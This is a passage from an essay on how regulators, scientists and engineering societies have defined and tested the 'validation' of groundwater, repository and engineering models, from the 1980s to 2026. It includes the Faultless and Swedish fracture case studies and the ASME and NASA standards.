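The critics would have agreed with much of the practical advice. The staff wrote that modellers should design experiments to distinguish between rival conceptual models, and that agreement with one experiment is not enough. If a model meant for large distances and long times fails over short ones, this is strong evidence against it. The staff particularly recommended using the site as its own natural analogue, by checking whether the models can reproduce how its water and chemistry evolved. This tests the models on the right rock over a long enough time, but the modellers already know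 the site's present state and have to infer much of its history.

The white paper was not formal guidance or an official staff position, so no applicant had to follow it. It offered no numerical criteria and expressed doubt that anyone could agree on a universal measure of a model's validity. It suggested only ranking the models by importance or sorting them into two to five groups.

### Weaker adjectives

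The Department of Energy softened its 1986 demand that a model reflect how the real world behaves. According to an appendix in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's white paper, the department's 1998 quality-assurance rules required a demonstration that the model was "an acceptable representation". But the rules were stricter about evidence, since modellers now had to compare their results with data they had not used to develop the model. If they had none, they could use another method, such as peer review, as long as they documented it.

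The Department still used "validate" in two ways in its five-volume assessment of the site, published in December 1998. The third volume said that calculations for the whole repository "can never be proven to be absolutely valid". The overview, presumably the part most people read, also said that nobody could prove such forecasts. But it added that experiments gave opportunities to validate the models, which would increase confidence that the repository would work as expected. A careful reader could work out that "validate" here meant something less than "prove", but Konikow and Bredehoeft had worried about readers who would not.

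The IAEA has changed its definition of validation more than once. The 1982 definition called for a "good representation". The 1993 edition of the agency's waste glossary instead required enough testing to ensure "an acceptable level of predictive accuracy" over the range of conditions in which people might apply the model, and noted that the acceptable level was a matter of judgement. The new definition was in one respect harder to satisfy, because for a repository those conditions extend over thousands of years.

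In the 2022 edition of its safety and security glossary, the IAEA defines model validation as determining whether a model is "an adequate representation of the real system" by comparing its predictions with observations. In a note on waste repositories, it adds that models "cannot be 'validated' for that which cannot be observed". For a repository, it says, validation means showing a basis for confidence through outside review, laboratory and field tests, and comparison with similar materials and geology. The IAEA thus accepts much of Konikow and Bredehoeft's conclusion, but it notes that regulators typically require such models to be fit for purpose and that national regulations typically still call this "validation".

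The 2022 edition is interim. In *what is meant by a cliff edge effect?*, the IAEA says it still has to reconcile differences in usage, particularly in nuclear security.

### "Evaluation" at the EPA

Unlike the waste agencies, the EPA often has to estimate people's exposure to a new chemical before anyone has released it, so there may be no field measurements. In January 1989 its Science Advisory Board resolved that models used in regulation needed to be "confirmed with laboratory and field data". This was five years before Oreskes and her colleagues recommended the word "confirmation", although the board also listed validation as one stage in the procedure. In its 1991 exposure guidelines, the agency told assessors to discuss the "validation status" of their models.

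In July 1994 Beck, Mulkey and Barnwell, a team from the agency and the University of Georgia, drafted a white paper called *Model Validation for Predictive Exposure Assessments*. They accepted that literal validation was impossible, and thought the paper by Oreskes and colleagues would probably be the last word on the philosophy for some time. So they concluded that the agency needed a different definition of validation, and proposed judging a model on its composition, its performance and the task it had to do, an idea whose theory others developed further. They also thought the variety of substitutes for "validation" showed people "groping for better words".

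The team noticed that a National Research Council committee had written "model evaluation" instead of "model validation" in its report on risk assessment that year. As far as the team knew, the committee had not explained why. They guessed that it had avoided "validation" because the term was too hard to define and because confidence in a model depended on the problem.

"Evaluation" became the usual term in this field. In 2007 another committee of the Council published a report on models in environmental regulation, which recommended that agencies keep evaluating a model throughout its life. The EPA's 2009 guidance on environmental models uses "model evaluation" for the whole process of deciding whether a model is good enough to support a decision. The agency prefers "corroboration" to "validation" for the comparison with data, because corroboration implies that a model is useful, not that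 it is true.

The term "evaluation" has a clear advantage because it doesn't imply that the model passed, but not everyone adopted it. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), which covers the mathematics of testing models, returned to "validation". It defined validation as assessing whether a physical quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, with the tolerance determined by the intended use.

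### Assurance and expectation

The rules for American repositories require support for the models and also set a standard for the whole decision. The NRC's rules of 1983 required "reasonable assurance". The EPA's general standard of 1985 for waste disposal required a "reasonable expectation" of compliance. Both agencies wrote special rules for Yucca Mountain in 2001, the EPA in 40 CFR 197 and the NRC in 10 CFR 63. According to the notice announcing the NRC's *Yucca Mountain Review Plan, NUREG-1804, Revision 2, Final Report* (2003), reasonable assurance applies until the repository closes, and reasonable expectation applies after that.

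The division seems to exist because workers can inspect and repair things while they are loading the waste, as at other nuclear plants, but after closure the case for safety rests on calculation. Under 40 CFR 197, reasonable expectation requires less than absolute proof, because absolute proof is unattainable, and it allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections. It also focuses assessments on the full range of reasonable input values rather than only extreme ones.

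Neither phrase means that a model is true, so the argument from logic does not apply to either. Both refer to how convinced a decision-maker must be, but neither defines that level, so regulators can set it differently. The American and Swedish staff noted in their white paper that both countries used the phrase "reasonable assurance" but applied different criteria.

The Yucca Mountain rules also changed what the models had to forecast. In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had said that no scientific analysis could predict how people would live near the site in the distant future, and had advised regulators to settle such matters by rule. NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review* lists the matters they settled this way. For example, for the period from 10,000 to a million years, the rules represent the future climate by a constant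 flow of water down through the rock, at a rate between 10 and 100 millimetres a year, so the applicant does not have to predict rainfall.

This turns part of the forecast into the kind of "what if" scenario that Oreskes recommends. The arrangement is honest as long as people remember that the calculated dose is what a person with specified habits would receive in a specified climate. The rules cannot stipulate that the model of the rock is right.

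The Department applied for its licence in June 2008 and asked to withdraw the application in March 2010. The licensing board suspended the hearing in September 2011, before opponents could cross-examine the modellers. After a court ordered the NRC to resume work, its staff finished their safety review in January 2015. They applied "reasonable expectation" to a complete set of repository models and found that the design met the requirements for the period after closure, but their finding was never tested in that hearing.

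### How much the dispute changed

The main changes in wording look like this:

| Body | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff | "a correct representation" (1984) | "sufficiently accurate for the purpose" (1999) |
| Department of Energy | "reflects the behavior of the real world" (1986) | "an acceptable representation" (1998) |
| IAEA | "a good representation of the actual processes" (1982) | "an acceptable level of predictive accuracy" (1993); "an adequate representation" (2022) |
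| USGS | "validation", "verification" | "history matching", "model testing" and similar terms (1993) |
| EPA | "validation status" (1991) | "model evaluation", "corroboration" (2009) |
| American repository rules | "reasonable assurance" (1983) | "reasonable expectation" for the period after closure (2001) |

The dispute clearly caused the change at the Geological Survey, which attached the paper to its memorandum. It also influenced the EPA's 1994 draft, which cites both papers, though the agency's advisers were already using "confirmed" in 1989. The evidence that it influenced the waste agencies is weaker. A definition based on intended use had existed since 1979, the Department of Energy's working group proposed in 1989 to judge models by their adequacy, and the Sandia report came out in 1991. "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable expectation" both predate the dispute. The results of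 INTRAVAL would have been a good reason for caution even without the arguments about Popper.

The papers probably made it harder for agencies to return to their earlier wording. The American and Swedish staff thought that Konikow and Bredehoeft's claim depended more on their strict definition of the term than on Popper, but agreed that the word "validation" could mislead the public and advised using it prudently. They also referred readers to Oreskes and colleagues on problems with the terminology.

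Practice changed too, though less than the vocabulary. The best example is at Yucca Mountain, where modellers began to predict what new boreholes and tunnels would reveal, such as how underground air pressure would respond to changes at the surface. They compared these predictions with the measurements before using the measurements to improve the model. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's white paper stresses that they had to record each prediction in advance, because data can't fairly test a model once they have been used to improve it. In most INTRAVAL cases, the modellers had known the results beforehand.

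These predictions tested single processes over fairly short periods, and the white paper accepts that nobody can validate the model of the whole system. It attributes the Department's testing requirements to the Commission's own regulations, not to the critics. The regulations had also required performance confirmation, a monitoring programme, from the start. Under the 2001 rules, this monitoring has to show, where practicable, whether underground conditions stay within the limits assumed in the licensing review. The NRC requires it to begin while the site is still under study and to continue until closure. It is the nearest thing to a post-audit in the repository rules, but it ends at the start of the period that the long-term models describe.

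### Germany in 2026

Germany is still choosing a site for a nuclear waste repository and has to consider how the repository would behave for a million years. Its waste-safety agency, BASE, held a workshop in 2021 on what people need to trust models, and three more followed between 2022 and 2025. In May 2026 the organisers published their personal view of the discussions, *Trust in Models* (Kock, Navarro and colleagues, 2026). They write that confirmation of a model increases with every failed attempt to show that it is inadequate or incorrect. They also recommend experiments for "validating" models, so the article uses both the old term and its proposed replacement, "confirmation".

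"Trust" is a riskier choice than either. Confirmation depends on evidence about the model, but a good presentation can increase an audience's trust without any new evidence. The participants disagreed about whether openness about a model's limitations helps or harms public trust. An agency that aimed for trust might decide to say less about those limitations. The organisers firmly recommend documenting assumptions and modelling choices, at least for other professionals, and think that modellers should tell people how much effort went into a result.

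Their advice about checking is more specific than their advice about wording. They recommend that if a regulator and a developer each use only one code, they use different ones. They found that teams given the same benchmark problem often get different answers because its description leaves out basic assumptions, such as how compressible the water is. They also warn that a model may gain an undeserved reputation when people treat its ability to produce a result as evidence that the result is correct.

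## 1996 to today: judging a model by whether it is adequate for a stated purpose

Oreskes and her colleagues argued that nobody can prove a model of an open system true, but people who use models rarely need them to be true. A town deciding how deep to set a pump needs to know whether the pump will run dry, and a model with the wrong recharge may still give the right answer. Many defenders of validation therefore now claim only that a validated model is good enough for a stated use. Regulators were moving towards similar wording in the 1990s. Ecologists and philosophers worked out what the claim involves, and hydrologists turned it into procedures.

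### Caswell and Rykiel

Caswell's remark that the same model could be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory rested on a distinction between models built for understanding and those built for prediction. As Rykiel summarises the argument, a model built for understanding is a scientific hypothesis, which tests can corroborate or refute, while a predictive model is more like a piece of engineering, which tests can validate or invalidate. On this view, showing that a fishery model misdescribes how cod feed refutes it as a theory but does not show that its catch forecasts are bad.

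In a 1996 paper, Rykiel defined validation as showing that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements. The modeller must first specify the model's purpose, the criteria it must meet, and the context in which it will operate. The context includes unwritten assumptions. For example, a model of the vegetation on Mount St Helens might assume that the volcano does not erupt. Field data could validate the model for quiet periods, but it would not apply to the plants that colonise the ground after an eruption. Anyone who uses a model in a new context has to validate it again.

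The definition lets modellers describe a process in a way they know to be false, if the simplification suits the purpose. But a vague claim of success is not enough, and Rykiel found that ecologists seldom specified the criteria or the context. They usually showed a graph of simulated and measured values and invited the reader to agree that the match was reasonable. As a starting point, he proposed that a dynamic model's most important outputs should fall within the 95 per cent confidence interval three-quarters of the time. He compared such conventions to the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, which is arbitrary but familiar to every ecologist. A convention would stop modellers from choosing a flattering standard, but no single number can suit models of both a fish pond and a waste repository, so he expected modellers to refine the convention to suit the purpose and the risk.

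### What adequacy requires

Caswell and Rykiel said less about what makes a model adequate and what counts as evidence that it is. The philosopher Wendy Parker took up these questions, first in a 2009 paper about climate models. Climate scientists know that their models are false in many respects, since the models divide the atmosphere into cells many kilometres wide and represent clouds with approximate formulas. Parker argued that scientists should therefore ask whether observations confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as predicting a rise in global temperature to within a stated margin, rather than whether observations confirm the model itself.

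Parker set out the account more fully in 2020. Whether a model is adequate depends on how it relates to the real system, who is using it, how they use it and in what circumstances. Suppose a flood forecaster has two hours to issue a warning. A model that takes three days to run is inadequate for that purpose, however accurate it is, and so is a model that needs an expert to run it if the forecaster is not one.

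She also distinguished succeeding with a model once from using a model that would very probably succeed on occasions of that kind. The 1965 forecast for the Blue River basin, in which two errors offset each other, succeeded only in the first sense. A licensing board needs a model that would very probably succeed at predicting something that will happen only once.

The two models of the 10-kilometre aquifer, which had identical water levels, show that a model can be adequate for one decision and not for another. Suppose the first model is right that the town's pumping will lower the water by 50 metres, while the second predicts 25. If the town sets its pump 60 metres down, both models correctly predict that it will keep working. If the town sets it 40 metres down, the second model wrongly predicts that it will keep working.

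The example also shows why a fit to past data is weak evidence that a model is adequate for a new task. After calibration, an inadequate model may fit the old data as well as an adequate one, as these two do. This is more likely when the new conditions differ greatly from the old ones. Parker had this concern about climate models, because scientists want to use them for greenhouse gas concentrations outside the modern record. Past data are stronger evidence when someone can argue that an error large enough to spoil the new use would have shown up in them. A bad fit need not count against a model if its purpose does not depend on the quantity it gets wrong.

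### Matching the test to the task

The four tests that Vít Klemeš proposed in 1986 follow the same principle, because each is meant for a different use. Splitting one river's record is enough for an engineer who only wants to fill a gap in it. Testing the model on a neighbouring river is for rivers with no gauge, and testing a model fitted to wet years on dry ones is for estimates under a changed climate. The hardest test, which combines those two, is for an ungauged river in a changed climate. Passing one test is not evidence that a model is adequate for a use that requires a harder one.

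Swain's model of the Coachella Valley had undergone only the easiest kind of test. Klemeš's scheme could not have provided a harder test, because no record of such heavy recharge existed, but using the scheme would have shown the model's users that this test was missing.

Klemeš did not specify how close a prediction has to be to the measurement. The hydrologist Keith Beven had shown that many different sets of inputs can fit the same river data, and in 2006 he proposed that modellers set "limits of acceptability" before they run a model. For each measurement, they choose the range in which a useful model's prediction should fall, allowing for measurement error and the user's needs. If a gauge is uncertain by 20 per cent during floods, the limits around a measured flow of 100 cubic metres a second might be 80 and 120. The modellers then run thousands of versions of the model and keep only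 those that stay within the limits. Ordinary calibration always produces a best-fitting version, even if all the versions are poor, but with limits fixed in advance the modellers may have to reject every one.

In 2022 Beven and colleagues applied this method to a model meant to predict how natural flood management would change a river's floods. No version of the model stayed within the limits over the whole range of flows, but some did for the flood peaks, which were the flows that mattered for this application.

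### Hassan's procedure at a nuclear test site

Ahmed Hassan of the Desert Research Institute in Nevada designed a procedure for contaminated sites where regulators have to accept a long forecast. The first site was in central Nevada, where the US government had set off a nuclear bomb called Faultless almost a kilometre underground in January 1968. A groundwater model predicted how far contamination would spread in 1,000 years. Because nobody knew exactly how the rock was arranged, the model had 500 versions, each with a different plausible arrangement. The Department of Energy and the State of Nevada accepted the model for this purpose, but their agreement required a five-year period to establish whether the model could produce meaningful results.

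Hassan, Chapman and colleagues (2006) chose what to test by how much it mattered to the forecast, as they report in *Validation Analysis of the Groundwater Flow and Transport Model*. For example, they looked for densely welded tuff, a hard volcanic rock, because only versions of the model with this rock near the explosion predicted any significant movement of contamination. Nevada approved the plan in December 2004, before the three test wells were drilled in 2005. The wells supplied 19 numerical measurements: nine heads, four conductivities and six vertical gradients. They also showed the rock type at 60 points in the model.

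The team scored each version on how well it matched the new measurements. If more than 40 per cent of the versions scored above a reference value, the model passed. It could still pass with fewer than 30 per cent, but only if more than half of the measurements fell inside the range that covered 95 per cent of the model's predictions. Further rules covered the cases in between, and three more statistical tests applied if the model failed both of the first two.

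Most of the tests indicated a major deficiency in the model. The heads at the depth of the explosion were much higher than predicted. In the upper part of the system, the measurements showed water being driven upwards, whereas the model predicted downward flow at every depth at two of the three wells. But the rock types mostly matched, and most of the conductivities were close to the most common values in the model. The exception was the densely welded tuff, which conducted water much less easily than the modellers had assumed. This lower conductivity should at least make contamination move more slowly than forecast.

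The team also found no tritium above background levels and took this as support for the prediction that contamination would not travel far. This support is probably weak. Water was still refilling the shattered rock above the blast site more than 50 years after the explosion, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2020 Postclosure Groundwater Monitoring and Inspection Report, Central Nevada Test Area* (2023), so almost any model would have predicted clean wells in 2005.

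In what they called a holistic evaluation, Hassan and colleagues then concluded that the model's main concepts were valid. They blamed the mismatch on the effects of the explosion and nearby faults, which the modellers had deliberately left out. In a simplified new model, faults that blocked the flow of water could have kept the pressure high for decades. Further wells confirmed that at least one fault, on the south-eastern side of the site, is a barrier. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that the water in the upper sediments stands about 250 feet (76 metres) higher on one side of it than on the other. The modellers therefore learned something true about the site from the failed test, but the finding also suggests that the original model, which was meant to predict where contamination will go, was missing a feature that affects where water goes.

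At Shoal, another Nevada test site, the same institute's attempt to validate a model ran into a problem with the model's context. SM Stoller Corporation's *Groundwater Model Validation for the Project Shoal Area, Corrective Action Unit 447* reviewed newer water levels for the Department and could not confirm that the model was validated. The levels gave no clear evidence of a prevailing horizontal direction of flow, and they were still changing, although the model assumed they had settled.

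### Pragmatic validation

In Sweden, the company responsible for nuclear waste, SKB, plans to bury spent fuel in granite 400 to 500 metres down, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. Water moves through this rock almost entirely in fractures. Lanyon, Davy and colleagues (2024), in *White paper essays on model validation*, developed an approach for models of such rock that they call pragmatic validation. One of the group, Stefan Finsterle, later judged how well modellers had followed it. Finsterle (2026), in *Evaluation of Task 10.2.2*, accepts the critics' premise that natural systems are open and that nobody can fully validate a model of one. The approach asks instead whether the model will help someone make a particular decision, and it has six steps:

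1. State what the model is for.
2. Identify the parts of the model that most affect the results for that purpose.
3. Choose outputs that someone can measure, and decide in advance how large an error is acceptable.
4. Work out which uncertain factors have the greatest effect on those outputs.
5. Predict new measurements under changed conditions, and compare the results with the criteria from step 3.
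6. Document everything and have sceptical outsiders review it.

The second and fourth steps save effort, because a modeller need not refine parts of the model that hardly affect the decision. The third matters most for the dispute over validation, because without it the fifth step produces a difference between prediction and measurement but no way to judge whether that difference is too large.

### Four teams and one fracture

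SKB's international task force tried the approach on a block of Swedish rock measuring 20 by 20 by 25 centimetres, with one natural fracture running through it. Experimenters attached boxes to opposite sides, used a raised bucket to push water through the fracture, and weighed what came out. They repeated this while a press squeezed the block, first at up to 8 megapascals (MPa) and later at up to 40. The weight of 500 metres of granite exerts about 13 MPa. They also opened the fracture, scanned both faces with a laser, and pressed film between the faces to record where they touched.

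Four teams received the scans and other data, but not the flow rates. They had to work out the shape of the gap between the faces, calculate how it closed under load, and predict the flow. The difficulty is that flow depends very strongly on the width of the gap. For water moving slowly between two smooth parallel plates, the flow is

Q = w a³ Δp / (12 μ L)

Here w is the width of the plates, L is their length, a is the gap between them, Δp is the difference in pressure and μ is the viscosity of the water. Because the gap is cubed, doubling it multiplies the flow by eight, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the flow by a thousand. Modellers call this the cubic law, and many apply it point by point to rough fractures.

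Most of the predictions were too high, by between one and several orders of magnitude:

| Team | Method | Predicted flow compared with measured flow | Team's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphos21 and KTH (Spain and Sweden) | Cubic law; separately, full equations of fluid motion | More than 1,000 times too high; about 100 times too high with the full equations | Scans alone are not enough to predict flow |
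| Technical University of Liberec (Czech Republic) | Rock as separate elastic columns; cubic law | About 10 times too high | The approach captures general behaviour reasonably well |
| VTT (Finland) | Detailed elastic contact; equations for slow flow in three dimensions | Thousands of times too high | The model failed |
| National Taiwan University and Taiwan Power Company | Elastic columns; cubic law | Measurements mostly within the predicted range | The model achieved validation |

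The Finnish team's figures show how a tiny error in the gap can do this. Under a load of 1 MPa, the team measured a flow of about 0.01 millilitres a second, but the model predicted 50 to 100. The team calculated that an even gap of 0.1 millimetres would carry about 3 millilitres a second. By the cubic law, the measured flow therefore corresponds to a gap of about 0.015 millimetres and the predicted flow to one of about 0.25 to 0.3, a difference of roughly the thickness of a few sheets of paper. The laser scans were precise only to 0.035 millimetres, more than the width of the gap the team was trying to find.

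The teams suggested many causes. Bits of rock had broken off when the experimenters opened the fracture, so the scanned faces no longer fitted together as tightly. The teams also had to reposition each face in the computer, where a small misalignment leaves extra space. The Finnish modellers had to keep the faces artificially apart, by up to 0.1 millimetres, for their calculation to run. Finsterle suspected that choices like these mattered more than the precision of the scanner.

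Most of the models correctly showed the flow falling steeply at first and then more slowly as the load increased. But any model in which pressure squeezes a fracture shut will predict less flow, so getting the direction right is weak evidence for a model. The Czech team's model did better, following the shape of the decline over several orders of magnitude.

### Missing criteria

The blind test succeeded in exposing a large, consistent error that good-looking simulations had hidden. The step meant to distinguish pragmatic validation from ordinary testing worked much less well. The organisers had deliberately left each team to define its model's purpose and the error it could accept. Most teams repeated the general objective of the exercise, and none said beforehand what difference between predicted and measured flow it would accept. Their verdicts therefore ranged from success to fundamental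 failure, and Finsterle found no rational justification for any of them. Some verdicts may have been too optimistic, and others too pessimistic about models that could still be useful.

The Finnish team did try to make its verdict explicit by inventing a "validity rank". The rank multiplies the number of phenomena in the model by the number of tests passed on single phenomena, and rises with each test passed on several phenomena together. The team aimed for 18 and scored 1.7. This makes clear which parts of the model had passed a test, but the rank still depends on what counts as a pass, and the formula doesn't account for the model's purpose.

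Several teams then adjusted their models to the flow data. Amphos21 and KTH multiplied the effective gap by 0.1, which gave about the right initial flow but the wrong decline under load. They later found that 0.2 might follow the decline better. The Taiwanese team had used flow data to set the coefficients in its flow formula. After Finsterle objected in a review, the team switched to the cubic law and calibrated the model only on how far the block had compressed. This was an improvement, but the team had already seen the flow data, so its good match is weaker evidence than a successful blind prediction would be.

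Data used to adjust a model can't then be used to test it, and Finsterle points out that if a team sets the fracture's flow properties directly from flow measurements, a good prediction afterwards is no longer evidence that anyone can calculate flow from a scan. The teams had also changed their methods little since an earlier exercise, although participants in that exercise had already worried that those methods made the fracture's gap too wide.

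Finsterle was closely involved in the work he judged, as his report acknowledges. He had helped to write the method, reviewed all four teams' reports before publication, and worked for SKB on the evaluation. If anything, this makes his criticism more credible, because it counts against the usability of a method he had helped to write. The teams were experts taking part in an exercise about validation, and they still left out the criteria. Modellers with a deadline and a client are unlikely to do better unless someone requires it.

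### Who sets the standard, and whether it can slip

Whoever sets the tolerance largely decides whether a model passes, and the measurements cannot show which criterion is right. Finsterle accepts that a criterion may be qualitative, and gives the example of a model reproducing the observed trend under load. Most of the models in the Swedish exercise would meet that criterion, but most would fail if they had to predict the flow to within a factor of five.

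The decision a model serves can often settle, at least partly, how much error is acceptable. In the earlier example of a repository with a limit of 15 millirem a year and a calculated dose of 6, the true dose could be two and a half times the calculated one without exceeding the limit. If the dose rises in proportion to the flow of water, the model may underestimate the flow by up to that factor and overestimate it by any amount. For this purpose, the errors in the Swedish exercise were mostly on the safe side. They would not be safe for predicting how soon the clay around the canisters takes up enough water to swell and seal them, because a model with too much flow would predict the swelling too early.

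Somebody still has to judge what limit is acceptable in a calculation like this, and people with different interests may judge differently. A model can be adequate for a company that wants to compare two designs and inadequate for a family that lives beside the site. Parker's account helps because it requires the user to be named, so anyone can ask whether the right user was chosen. At Faultless, the Department of Energy and the State of Nevada agreed on the standard. The valley's residents did not set it, although the state was supposed to represent them.

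Another danger is that someone will loosen the standard until the model passes. Rykiel lists four things a modeller can do after a failed test: recalibrate the model, change its structure, restrict it to a smaller range of uses, or declare it invalid. The first three keep the model in use. Restricting its use is honest if the modeller gives up the wider claim. Beven's flood model passed only for flood peaks, so nobody should use it to estimate how much water a river will carry in a drought. But a modeller who widens the tolerance after seeing the results is still making the same claim, with less evidence for it.

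Fixing the criteria in advance prevents this only if they are strict enough. At Faultless, if the model's 95 per cent ranges had been right, about 18 of the 19 measurements should have fallen inside them, but the plan would have let the model pass with 10. If the measurements were independent, a model with correct ranges would do that badly about once in nine million tries. They were not independent, since the model's errors for heads in the same well tend to be similar, but the pass mark was still very low. The plan was useful, though, because it put the pass marks on record before the drilling. Readers can therefore see that the model did badly on most of the tests and that the favourable verdict came from a separate judgment by its evaluators. In the Swedish exercise, readers have no such record to check the verdicts against.

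### When nobody can test the purpose

Modellers could compare their predictions with measurements from the wells in Nevada and the block of Swedish granite. Nobody will ever have such measurements for the main purpose of a repository model, which is to show that little waste will reach people over a very long time. The claim that the model is adequate for this purpose is itself a claim about an open system, and to that extent the problem Oreskes and her colleagues described returns.

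The validation problem returns in a weaker form, because adequacy for a decision usually requires much less than truth. Lanyon and colleagues concede that SKB's models have to cover at least 100,000 years using data from a few deep boreholes, and that this "obviously cannot be made with large detail and certainty". They aim for bounding estimates credible enough to convince the scientific community. A bound is easier to defend than a forecast, but only if the modellers know whether their errors make the estimate too high or too low. In the Swedish exercise, nearly all the errors were overestimates of flow, and the teams learned how large they were only when they saw the measurements.

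It therefore helps to divide an untestable purpose into parts, some of which can be tested. Sweden will probably be under ice again within the next 100,000 years. A kilometre of ice exerts a pressure of about 9 MPa, and Lanyon and colleagues expect the weight of the ice and its later melting to squeeze and relax the fractures, possibly changing permanently how easily water flows through them. The experimenters' press went well beyond that load, so a laboratory can test how a fracture closes, but not how often the ice will return or which minerals will dissolve or grow in the gaps over thousands of years. For those parts, the modellers have to argue from chemistry, from the traces of past ice ages and from the margin between the calculated dose and the limit. If the margin is large, a crude argument may be enough. If it is small, calling the model adequate for its purpose is nearly as strong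 a claim as calling it correct was in the 1980s, and no easier to test.

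## 1998 to today: engineering standards that define and measure validation

The teams that modelled the Swedish fracture never said how large an error they would accept. Engineers who design aircraft, engines and medical implants also have to decide how much error is acceptable, and since the late 1990s their professional societies have written standards for this. The societies kept the word "validation", but mostly use it to mean measuring a model's error under stated conditions.

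### Why engineers kept the word

The first of these documents was the *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), which the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) wrote for people who calculate airflow by computer. The guide follows the US Department of Defense in defining validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world, given its intended uses.

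Someone who determines how accurately a model represents the real world does not claim that the model is true, so the argument from closure does little to weaken this definition. But its wording is easy to misread. In the guide's abstract, the institute describes validation as determining "if a computational simulation represents the real world", which sounds like a yes-or-no question and is close to the Department of Energy's 1986 definition.

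Engineers also had practical reasons to think they could validate a numerical model. An aircraft maker can put a scale model in a wind tunnel, bend a wing until it breaks, and fly the finished aircraft for hundreds of hours before it carries passengers. The atmosphere is an open system too, but aircraft makers, unlike repository designers, can repeat their tests in conditions close to those of use and correct the numerical model after each failure.

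Military modellers also cannot stage a war to test their simulations. Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation (not the Davis of the Sandia report) examined these simulations for the Pentagon in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (1992). Davis warned that people who misunderstood the subject might demand a degree of validation that is "impossible even in principle". Davis kept the term "validation", but wanted every judgement of validity to be provisional, apply to one use of the model, and include a statement of confidence. Proper testing could take a fifth of the cost of developing a model, and Davis thought sponsors who would not pay for it should attempt less or claim less.

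The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first guide, V&V 10 for solids and structures, by 2006, according to the trade magazine Machine Design. It later published V&V 20 for fluid flow and V&V 40 for medical devices. NASA issued its own standard in 2008, partly in response to the investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements, but a NASA project must follow them only if its managers require it. V&V 10 and the NASA standard both define validation in nearly the same words as the aerospace guide. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) collects the vocabulary.

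These are the latest editions:

| Standard | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| AIAA G-077 | Fluid flow | 1998, reaffirmed 2002 |
| ASME V&V 10 | Solids and structures | 2019 |
| ASME V&V 20 | Fluid flow and heat transfer | 2009, reaffirmed 2021 |
| ASME V&V 40 | Medical devices | 2018 |
| ASME VVUQ 1 | Terminology | 2022, next edition due 2027 |
| NASA-STD-7009B | All NASA models and simulations | 2024 |

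The longer prefix, VVUQ, adds "uncertainty quantification", which means working out how uncertain a result is. ASME now uses it for the whole series.

### Checking the mathematics first

Engineers use "verification" only for checks on the mathematics. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular calculation. Both come before validation, which compares the model's results with real-world observations.

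The ridge-and-river problem is a good test of a program because it has an exact answer, but few problems do. Engineers get round this by choosing an answer first and then working out which inputs would produce it. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) includes an example of this "method of manufactured solutions".

The method works for groundwater too. Suppose the tester decides that the head between the ridge and the river should follow a cosine curve, from 5 metres at the ridge to zero at the river:

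h(x) = 5 cos(πx/2L)

With nothing changing over time, the groundwater equation says that the recharge must equal −T times the second derivative of h. That gives

R(x) = 5T (π/2L)² cos(πx/2L)

For a transmissivity of 500 square metres a day and a length of 5 kilometres, the recharge is 0.247 millimetres a day at the ridge and falls to zero at the river. The tester gives the program this recharge and checks whether it reproduces the cosine. The recharge need not match real rainfall, because the test checks only whether the program solves its equations. The same method works for much more complicated equations.

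Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the actual calculation, whose exact answer is unknown. The model divides the ground, or the air around a wing, into cells, and this division causes an error. For example, a groundwater model might give a hydraulic head of 5.16 metres with coarse cells, 5.04 with cells half as wide, and 5.01 with cells half as wide again. The result changed by 0.12 and then by 0.03, a quarter as much. If each halving divides the error by four, the remaining error is a third of the last change, or 0.01, and the exact solution of the equations is a head of 5.00 metres.

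Verification is about as close to certainty as modelling gets, but it doesn't show whether the equations describe the real aquifer, because a program can solve the wrong equations accurately. Babuška and Oden (2006) argued in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify codes and solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

### Measuring the error at one point

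Suppose engineers want to know how much heat a tube with metal fins gives off, as in a car radiator. The simulated value S is 105 watts and the measured value D is 100. The difference, E = S − D, is 5 watts. It is tempting to call this the error of the model, but other errors contribute to it:

E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

Here δ_model is the error from wrong or missing physics, which is what the engineers want to know. The others come from the inputs, the numerical solution and the measurement. Nobody knows their exact values, but engineers can estimate a typical size, or standard uncertainty, for each. Solution verification supplies u_num. Varying the inputs over their plausible ranges supplies u_input, and the quality of the instruments determines u_D. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

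u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²

With uncertainties of 1, 2 and 2 watts, u_val² is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so u_val is 3. The model error is therefore between about 2 and 8 watts (5 ± 3). If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent interval is about twice as wide, from −1 to 11 watts. The model probably overestimates the heat, but this wider interval includes zero, so the engineers cannot rule out that its physics is right.

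A finned tube is also the worked example in V&V 20. ASME analyses it twice, the second time with a model that includes the resistance to heat flow where the fin meets the tube. This is a good use of the method, because a model error clearly larger than u_val gives engineers reason to look for missing physics.

The number u_val describes the test more than the model. If the engineers had used poor instruments, with a u_D of 10 watts, u_val would be just over 10 watts, and the model error would lie between about −5 and 15 watts. The model would be no better or worse, but its error would be less certain.

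Uncertain inputs have the same effect in groundwater models. If the transmissivity in the ridge-and-river model could be half or double the assumed value, the calculated head could be from 2.5 to 10 metres, so a measured head of 8 metres cannot show that the model is wrong. Carrera's group made much the same point in 1993.

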